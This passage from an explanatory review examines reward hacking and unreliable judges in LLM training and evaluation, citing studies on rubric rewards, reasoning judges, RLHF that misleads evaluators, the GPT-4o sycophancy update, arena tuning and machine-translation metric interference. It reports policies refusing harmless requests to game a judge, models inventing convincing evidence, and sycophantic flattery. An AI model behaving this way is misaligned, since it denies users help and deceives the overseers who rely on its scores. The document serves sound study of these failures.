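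In the last row, the reward used a single requirement, and appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to the broad requirements, which the reward still adds together, but a single requirement leaves nothing to add, so something else must account for more than half of the loss. A plausible cause is that the rubrics do not forbid burying the decision under material that nobody asked for. The rewritten requirements did name some ways to fail, and removing those clauses lowered appropriateness by another 2.3 points.

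Physicians wrote the appropriateness criteria, but a model applied them. On HealthBench's existing physician labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an agreement score of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. This is respectable, though the labeled answers did not come from the trained models. The 28-point fall is also too large to be ordinary noise in the judge, especially since it appeared in every training run.

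### Where the judges disagreed

The same researchers asked two judges to compare answers without a rubric, considering usefulness, relevance, fit to the user and unnecessary length. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and pairs where the verdict changed with the order of the answers.

| Trained model | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | GPT-5.6-luna (%) |
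|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weighted sum | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science, weighted sum | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue, weighted sum | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing, weighted sum | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Medicine, rewritten criteria | 33.1 | 80.2 |
| Science, rewritten criteria | 1.6 | 59.7 |

Both judges found that training on the weighted sum had made the medical answers worse and the writing better. They disagreed on science. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always chose the trained model, while GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained one. The disagreement is less clear when ties are included, because GPT-5.6-luna had no stable preference in 134 of 300 science comparisons. Still, a team using only one of these judges could have reported that training made the science answers better or worse, depending on which judge it used.

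The judges also disagree about the proposed remedy. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the model trained on rewritten criteria to the untrained one in two thirds of decided comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in four fifths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the new criteria, but that does not appear to explain its preference. It rated every trained model in the table more favorably than GPT-5.6-luna did, including those it had not helped train, and the appropriateness score it gave changed by less than two points when another model wrote the criteria.

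Mahmoud and colleagues' science run doesn't settle the matter either. GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, chose even the model trained with the strong judge only 37.6 percent of the time. This is closer to GPT-5.6-luna's results, but both judges come from OpenAI and may share a bias toward shorter answers. A third judge could break the tie and still be wrong. Judgments from scientists on a sample of the disputed pairs would be better evidence, but neither study collected any.

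### High scores for useless answers

In those experiments, other judges' scores at least showed that something was wrong. The most worrying result comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study that tested whether judges that reason before giving a score are safer to train against. It followed the design of Gao and colleagues' overoptimization experiments, with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge whose scores stood in for true quality.

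The gold judge scored answers to a wide range of prompts from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3 models. Some judges output a score directly. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning to predict its scores. Each judge supplied the reward for training three policies, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

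Almost every policy eventually scored close to the maximum with its own training judge, but its score from the gold judge depended on how the training judge had been trained. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa, multiplied by 100. The researchers measured it before training any policy against the judge.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policy's late score from gold judge |
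|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict whether policies would hack it. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained with it hacked it. For the judges without reasoning, the gold judge worked as an independent check, giving low scores to policies whose training scores were near the maximum. Using a larger judge delayed the hacking but did not prevent it.

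Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same trick throughout. The policy refused ordinary, harmless requests and added text that made the refusal look deserving of a high mark. Such answers are worthless to the user, even though the last two rows look like a success. The gold judge's score had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the policy had discovered this trick.

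After early experiments, the researchers had added warnings against manipulation to the judge's prompt. They reworded and restructured it several more times and added rules against this particular trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. The simple instruction that exposed false claims of compliance in Wang and colleagues' model was therefore not a general solution.

A different benchmark with a different judge did not expose the problem either. Liu and colleagues tested the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6 percent on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 and behind only o3 at 92.4, but it scored 39.1 percent on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, had also learned to address the judge instead of the user. It scored 90.8 percent on creative writing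 and 86.2 on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8. The policies that started from Qwen models scored much lower on the benchmark.

High scores from two judges therefore did not reflect real quality, even though the second judge had no part in training and used a different format and different prompts. Both judges were OpenAI models, and the researchers do not report scores from another company's judge, so it is unclear how widely the trick would have worked. A low score from a second judge is a good reason to investigate a model, but this experiment shows that a high score does not make investigation unnecessary.

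### Shared errors and related judges

The two 4B judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, but the gold judge exposed only the policies trained with the one that had no access to its reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning makes a training judge more effective. Another explanation fits what the Llama policy wrote at least as well. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also make the same mistakes, so a policy that learns to fool the imitator can also fool the gold judge.

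The researchers tried to avoid this kind of connection by not using a Qwen model as the gold judge, since their training judges were Qwen models. But they trained those judges on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, which created a new connection that readers could not see from the company names alone.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has more direct evidence that related judges share errors. It scored the medical answers with both a second Doubao model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both recorded a loss of appropriateness, but the loss was smaller under the Doubao model. Before training, on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, the Doubao model passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed. After the policy was trained against another Doubao model, that share rose to nearly half. Much of what the policy had learned evidently also earned passes from the second Doubao model, as with the correlated second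 judge in the best-of-16 example.

Using several companies' models reduces this risk, but perhaps not by much. In Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, each judge matched the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 percent of criteria, and comparison with the expert labels suggests that the judges also make many of the same errors. If three judges were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, all three would reject only about half of the criteria that the experts marked as failed (0.8³ = 0.51). If the experts had failed half of all criteria, counting only unanimous rejections as fails would then give a macro-F1 of about 74. The panel's unanimous rejections scored 80, as high as the individual judges, so the three must disagree with the experts on mostly the same criteria. The experts were probably wrong on some of these, so it is hard to say how many are shared errors.

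Weak and strong judges also fail in similar ways. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria into three types:

- Partial matches (36 percent): the answer meets only some parts of a criterion.
- Unstated content (35 percent): the judge credits something that the answer only implies.
- Loose matches (29 percent): the answer covers the right topic but not the specific point.

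GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. The two judges may have erred on different answers, and another model sorted the errors. Still, a policy that learns to refer to a requirement without meeting it is exploiting a weakness that a better judge also has but shows less often.

A judge may also show self-preference, favoring answers from itself or from related models. These experiments contain little direct evidence of this, though one result hints at it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' search for a training judge, Qwen3-30B graded answers from the older Qwen2.5-7B. It credited 37 percent of medical criteria and 31 percent of science criteria against the panel's verdict, and it almost never made the opposite mistake. GPT-4o-mini's figures were 10 and 20 percent. Favoritism within the Qwen family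 would produce this pattern, but so would general leniency. Every answer in the test came from a Qwen model; grading another company's answers as well would have distinguished the two explanations.

Self-preference cannot explain why GPT-4.1 rated the Llama policy so highly, since that policy started from a Meta model. Checking that a judge and a policy come from different companies is therefore not enough, because training can fit a policy to a judge unrelated to its base model.

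### What people checked

People contributed to most of these studies, but usually before the trained model existed. For example, in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) had specialists at the investment company Vanguard grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades, then turned the explanations into a rubric for a model judge. Before using the judge for training, they checked that it ranked rewrites as the specialists did. This is a sensible way to catch a bad rubric early, but good agreement at that stage does not guarantee that the judge will remain reliable during training, as the results with reasoning judges showed.

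| Study | What people did | Did people rate the trained model's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Experts labeled answers from GPT-4 models | No |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Physicians had written the held-out criteria and labeled older answers | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Physicians had written the medical benchmark's rubrics | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Researchers inspected some answers | Not systematically |
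| Liu and colleagues | Researchers read more than 100 answers | Not systematically |
| Bansal and colleagues | Specialists graded query rewrites before training | No |

The direction of the medical result is fairly secure without human ratings, because two groups found it using different policies, training judges and evaluation judges, and one group used criteria that physicians had written. The size of the effect is less certain because no physician compared the trained and untrained models' answers. Doctors might prefer the untrained model 78 percent of the time, or only slightly more than half the time.

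Liu and colleagues knew which model had written the answers they read and were looking for the reason behind its scores, so their reading was not strictly a human audit. It was enough to catch such a blatant failure, because the trick was obvious in any one of the answers. The longer medical answers are harder to judge because they contain real advice. Deciding whether they are worse than the originals takes medical knowledge and a blind comparison.

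## Cases where human approval was misled

Asking people to rate the trained models' answers would not automatically have settled those disagreements, because people also misjudge answers. How badly depends on what they do and how much time they have. Human evidence comes in three main kinds:

- Quick preference. Someone reads an answer for a few seconds or minutes and decides whether it seems good, or better than another. Thumbs-up clicks, leaderboard votes and much paid rating work belong here.
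- Careful expert checking. Someone who knows the subject compares the answer with the evidence and has enough time to do it.
- Measured success. Researchers test whether the user solved the problem or ended up with a working program, whether or not the user liked the help.

The best-documented failures all involve quick preference.

### Evaluators with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers usually train a reward model to predict people's judgments, then train a policy to get higher scores from that model. The experiment used two tasks and models with 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

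In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and argued for its choice. Evaluators hired through Upwork had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program, and students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the policy before or after RLHF.

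Wen and colleagues could check these verdicts because both tasks had known solutions. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the answer to each reading question, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests.

For reading, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. For programming, the reward was given to any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

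| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The last column is the evaluators' false-positive rate, calculated on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. They had not been much better than chance before training either, which suggests that three minutes was too short for the task.

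Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness does not explain the decline. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the programmers relied on their own tests. In one example, its program passed all of those tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set.

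### What the replication changed

The reading result now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each story to about 480 tokens before passing it to the policy. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story at all. Under these conditions, a policy can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

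They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They report no reward hacking in that run either, but they counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell while the reward rose. The original claim requires only that approval rise while accuracy stays flat.

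The rerun covered only the version with Chatbot Arena votes and did not repeat the human study. The programming result has held up better. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

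In the same post, Wen and colleagues reply that they stand by their claim. They argue that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check it. Such conditions do exist, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction, so it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models.

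The human measurements are still informative because people did accept those wrong answers. They show that quick human verdicts are unreliable for answers from a policy whose judge could not see the evidence. Some of the model judges in earlier sections also could not see the evidence, so a hurried human audit of their policies could miss the same errors. The experiment does not discredit careful checking, since people without a time limit supplied the correct answers that exposed the problem.

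### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem in a real product when it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24, 2025. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

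OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update, which passed review, included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the post reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks.

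Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small share of them. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. Despite the testers' impressions, the company released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

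The A/B test could not provide an independent check, even though people were the judges. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the measures it uses in such tests, and the same kind of click had just become part of the reward. If users tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their clicks will agree more and get more thumbs-up clicks from new users.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to rely more on hands-on testing and to let some users choose to try updates early. In its first post about the incident, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

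The case shows that quick preference judgments are unreliable, both as a reward and as a release test. It offers only modest support for expert checking, because the testers sensed that something was wrong but did not identify it. Their work, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks," is quite different from comparing answers with evidence. The post includes no measurement of whether the update left users better or worse off.

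### Tuning a model to voters

Earlier that month, Meta had released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). In its announcement, reproduced by Willison, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version." This version ranked second to Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed they could download this version, then noticed that the downloadable model lacked its lively, emoji-filled style.

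LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta said it had optimized this version for "conversationality." LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." The version Meta released scored below older models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro when LMArena tested it, according to the news site AiNews.

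Voters may simply have enjoyed those answers more, without being fooled. The mistake was to treat their votes as a measure of general quality, and to apply that measure to a different model. The two versions may also have differed in more than style, so the fall in the ranking does not show how many votes the length and emoticons added.

A developer can also raise its leaderboard score without any tuning, by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the arena let a few companies do this privately. They identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately before the release of Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores had independent random errors, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average, for the same reason that the best of 16 answers is overrated.

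Training on the arena's data also helps. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark resembling the arena's prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Some of this gain may be real improvement on that kind of prompt. The team discloses that several of its members work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

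### How consistent are human raters?

Raters often disagree even when no one has tuned a model to please them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured this with a test suite called SAGE, which is unrelated to the search-based test of the same name described earlier. They had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 questions. Each question had six answers, which made 15 pairs per question. Two students judged each pair, each seeing the answers in a different order.

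The two students gave conflicting verdicts on 14.5 percent of pairs in the easier set, where the answers came from six models of widely varying ability, and on 33.2 percent in the harder set, where one capable model wrote all six answers. People took their time over these judgments, averaging 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easier set and 10.4 on the harder one. The harder set is closer to what a judge scores during GRPO training.

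Feng and colleagues also counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking of the six answers. On the harder set, this averaged 6.5 of the 30 verdicts per question. About 5 of these changes are needed to reconcile pairs on which two students disagreed, so contradictions across different pairs account for only a small share of the changes.

These results are not directly comparable with those for model judges, because the human figures compare two people and the model figures compare one judge with itself. Two students with firm but different tastes would look inconsistent by the human measure. On the harder set, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on 25.0 percent of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 43.6 percent. The study shows that a single person's preference is an unreliable label when answers are close in quality, but not that people reverse their judgments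 more often than models do.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would notice that their choices had been swapped. Fifty people picked the better of two answers, then explained why on a separate page. In a fifth of the trials, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the swap in 91 percent of those trials. After choosing an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant defended the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate."

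The page did not show the two answers side by side, so noticing a swap depended partly on memory, and some participants may have noticed without objecting. The participants' original choices could still have been sensible. But their explanations for swapped answers were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a plausible written reason is weak evidence that a rater chose carefully. Participants also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

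High agreement among raters also doesn't rule out a shared bias. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the full tests, presumably because the evaluators all relied on similar simple tests.

Tone and length are common sources of shared bias. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long-winded. In another study they cite, a model trained on a reward learned from StackExchange upvotes wrote longer answers of lower quality. Wu found that a reward model can also rely more on length when its training labels carry little information. As he randomly reversed more of the labels, up to half, the correlation between the model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. Reversing only 10 percent lowered the model's accuracy by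 less than one point, so a routine accuracy check would probably have missed the damage.

### Careful checking and measured success

Careful checking catches errors that quick preference judgments miss, but only if the checker looks at the evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of an answer with an invented citation, which looks the same as a properly sourced one until someone looks up the reference. Preference labelers usually skip that step. Even experts who do check can miss errors, like the specialists who missed errors introduced into research reports.

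In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared user approval with measured success, which doesn't depend on what the user liked. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy ahead of agreement, left one at its default and made two sycophantic to different degrees. On TruthfulQA, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version toward a wrong answer. In separate studies, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version, and 198 people each used one for feedback on two emails they had written.

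| Version | Accuracy under pressure (%) | Satisfaction compared with accuracy-first (5-point scale) | Gain in email quality (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9 | – | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

People were least satisfied with the most accurate version of the model and rated it less respectful than the other three. Extra sycophancy did not make the model more popular than the default, which already agreed with users most of the time. A team choosing by satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate version, even though the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

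The three measurements come from separate tasks, so the study does not show that people prefer false answers. Naveed and Fain did not separate agreement from warmth, and users may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its disagreement. The emails, about a wrong order and noisy neighbors, may have been too easy to reveal a difference in how well the versions helped. GPT-5.6 Sol graded them, so even this measure of success relied on a model judge.

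Sycophancy does more harm when the user starts with a mistaken belief. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared more and less sycophantic assistants for novices working on a technical task. According to Naveed and Fain's summary, the more sycophantic assistants could keep users from correcting their misconceptions. On questions containing a misconception, a model judge found the more sycophantic assistant more validating 90 percent of the time but more accurate only 23 percent of the time. A human annotator's ratings showed the same pattern. In a satisfaction survey, users could easily have favored the assistant that was worse for them.

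None of these cases discredits measured success, but a weak measure of it can fail in the same way as approval. Wen and colleagues used two simple tests to reward their programming policy, which learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. They could see this because their final evaluation used the full set of tests, most of which had played no part in the reward.

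## Machine translation, where human ranking overrides the metrics

Machine translation has a longer record of careful human evaluation. WMT, the field's annual conference, runs a competition in which teams translate newly collected texts and paid annotators decide the official ranking. Many teams tune their systems with automatic metrics, and the organizers use the same or related metrics for a preliminary ranking. Both rankings are public, so anyone can compare them to see how much the human evaluation changed.

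### How a learned metric scores and selects translations

Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Learned metrics such as COMET and MetricX predict the rating a person would give. They are multilingual language models fine-tuned on translations that people have already rated, often at earlier WMT competitions. Their input is the source text, the translation and usually a reference. Quality estimation metrics such as CometKiwi work without a reference, so they can score translations of texts that no person has translated.

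Developers use these metrics to build systems in several ways:

- Filtering. They score a large pool of example translations and train only on the best.
- Reranking. They apply best-of-n sampling, with a quality estimation score choosing among the candidate translations.
- Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The system outputs the candidate that is closest to all the others.
- Reward. The metric supplies the score for reinforcement learning or ranks pairs for preference optimization.

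MBR decoding scores each candidate translation using the other candidates as references. For a source text x and candidates y₁ to yₙ, it picks the yᵢ with the highest average M(x, yᵢ, yⱼ) over the other candidates yⱼ, where M is the metric. Suppose candidate A scores 0.9 against B and 0.8 against C, while B and C score 0.6 against each other. A averages 0.85, B 0.75 and C 0.70, so the system outputs A. The hope is that an error in one candidate seldom recurs in the others.

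All of this is common practice. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report that 11 of the 36 teams used MBR decoding and 9 used quality estimation. The organizers also supplied CometKiwi scores with the recommended training data to make filtering easier.

### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls circular evaluation "metric interference," a term that includes cases where the metric only filtered the training data or chose among finished translations. Several of the researchers work at Unbabel, the translation company behind COMET and the Tower translation models, so they were partly examining their own products.

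They tested data filtering by training a small Gemma model four times, each time on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. They picked one set at random and used CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX to select one each of the other three. On English–Chinese, every filtered model scored best on the metric used to select its data. For instance, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection scored 73.0 on CometKiwi, compared with 72.1 for the model trained on MetricX's selection and 67.8 for the one trained on random data. Filtering beat random selection on most metrics, including the word-counting ones, but the scores could not show which filter was best.

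MBR decoding had a stronger effect. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter Tower model write 20 candidates for each English text and compared the MBR choice with greedy decoding, which simply takes the most probable next word each time. These are the scores for the Chinese translations:

| Output | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.2 | 44.5 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 81.2 |
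| MBR with COMET | 39.8 | 40.2 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.9 | 39.1 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 81.7 |

According to a calibration that Pombal and colleagues cite, people would normally prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90 percent of the time after a COMET gain of this size. But the score on BLEURT, another learned metric, fell slightly. The falls in chrF and BLEU are weaker evidence, because those metrics penalize any wording that differs from the reference, even if it is good. Earlier human evaluations had favored MBR over greedy decoding, so some of the improvement is probably real.

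Two model judges behaved the same way on Chinese–English. When Prometheus 2 chose the output, its own average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

The distortion is clearer in individual translations than in averages. When the researchers replaced the 7-billion-parameter Tower with a 70-billion-parameter one, an improvement that involved no metric, COMET and chrF scores moved in the same direction for more than 70 percent of translations. With COMET-based MBR, the two scores moved in opposite directions for about a third. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points on average.

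A common precaution is to tune on one metric and report another. Pombal and colleagues found that BLEURT-based MBR also distorted COMET scores, though less strongly. "Distorted" here means that COMET was higher than expected from the change in chrF, which is itself a poor measure of translation quality. On English–Chinese, however, the average COMET score fell slightly under BLEURT-based MBR, as the table shows.

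Human scores from WMT's 2024 competition give the argument firmer support. A Tower system using COMET-based MBR decoding came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but not in the human ranking. Pombal and colleagues checked how closely various metrics matched human rankings of Tower and its rivals. COMET, though compromised by its use in Tower's decoding, did as well as the alternatives, so switching to another learned metric would not have helped.

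### Correcting a compromised metric

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which needs no human ratings. It estimates the COMET scores a system's translations would have received if the system had not been tuned on COMET. The method takes translations from a system that did not use COMET and learns to predict each one's COMET score from its scores on several other metrics. The researchers used a random forest for this, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees. They then applied it to the tuned system's translations and used the predicted COMET scores in place of the actual ones.

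The test used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares two p-values for each pair of systems, one for whether human raters prefer the first system and one for whether the metric scores it higher. The accuracy is one minus the average gap between the p-values. A metric therefore loses accuracy when it ranks two systems in the wrong order, and also when its scores separate them more clearly than the human ratings do.

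| Method | All comparisons with Tower | Comparisons with the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| Average of several metrics, as WMT computes it | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust was the most accurate method in both columns, but across all comparisons it beat uncorrected COMET by only 0.0001. Its advantage among the strongest systems is larger but still small, and is based on at most three rivals in each language pair. A version using only reference-based metrics reached 0.866, compared with 0.846 for the best simple average of the same metrics. The researchers found that version by trying many combinations on the same test data, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

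Better tuning also cannot stop the method from predicting too high a score when all the other metrics overrate the same feature of a translation. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that interference affects the inputs, and hope that using many metrics dilutes the bias.

### How people rank translations at WMT

Annotators at WMT25 scored systems in 16 language pairs, using a protocol called Error Span Annotation for 14 of them. The annotator reads the source and the translation side by side, marks each error as minor or major, and then scores the passage, usually a paragraph, from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make the score depend less on a general impression.

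For English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, professional translators used the older Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They gave each error a severity and a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a formula turned these into a score.

The annotators' backgrounds varied by language. Microsoft supplied experienced translators and linguists for Chinese and Japanese, and the Icelandic annotators were translators with 3 to 25 years of experience. Linguists, researchers and students at Charles University annotated the Czech pairs. For six languages, including Russian and Egyptian Arabic, the crowdsourcing company Toloka selected bilingual workers who had performed well in the past.

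Under Error Span Annotation, the organizers collected two scores for each passage and had every annotator complete the same control task so that they could compare annotators. The 14 language pairs required about 106,000 scores and about 2,100 hours of work, based on the average times that Kocmi and colleagues report. This process was very different from Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, in which three-minute verdicts failed.

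The official ranking gives each system a range of places. If a system is ranked 2–4, the differences between it and its neighbors within those places are not statistically significant.

### Where the two rankings differed

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, a ranking based only on automatic metrics, before the human results were in. They warned that it "may be biased in favor of systems that employ re-ranking techniques" and that the human ranking would replace it. Their score, AutoRank, averages five metrics for most languages: XCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi, and two model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, both using a prompt called GEMBA. They rescale the average so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets a score equal to the number of systems. A system with an AutoRank of 4 is therefore not necessarily in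 fourth place.

The table compares places directly. It counts only the machine systems that people also scored, 18 in each of these pairs.

| Language pair | System | Automatic place | Human place | Reported use of metrics or candidate selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 12–13 | Metrics as reward |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Wenyiil | 2 | 16–17 | MBR, quality estimation |
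| English–Egyptian Arabic | Command A | 15 | 2 | None |
| English–Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 7 | Metrics as reward |
| English–Japanese | In2x | 2 | 12 | MBR |
| English–Japanese | Mistral-Medium | 10 | 3 | None |
| English–Italian | Laniqo | 10 | 18 | MBR, quality estimation |
| English–Russian | Claude 4 | 12 | 5 | None |

These are some of the largest moves, and they fit the warning. The systems that fell had used metrics or selected among candidates, while those that rose were general-purpose models that the organizers had simply prompted to translate. One exception is Algharb, which also used MBR and quality estimation but rose from fourth place to first in English–Chinese.

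Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with only 7 billion parameters, is the clearest case. AutoRank put it first in every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Human evaluators put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs, and Shy much less often. Shy's developers had trained it with GRPO, using XCOMET-XXL and the GEMBA prompt with DeepSeek V3 as the reward. AutoRank used a smaller version of XCOMET and the same prompt with other models. The reward and the benchmark were therefore related but not identical, as in the situation Pombal and colleagues had warned about. Kocmi and colleagues say only that the training "may" explain the discrepancy, since nobody entered a version of Shy without that training.

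Shy was still a good system. In 12 of the 14 pairs that AutoRank scored with learned metrics, people ranked it among the top five machine systems. It was also the best small open system in 10 pairs. Its first places in the automatic ranking overstated its quality, much as the winner's score was inflated in the best-of-16 example.

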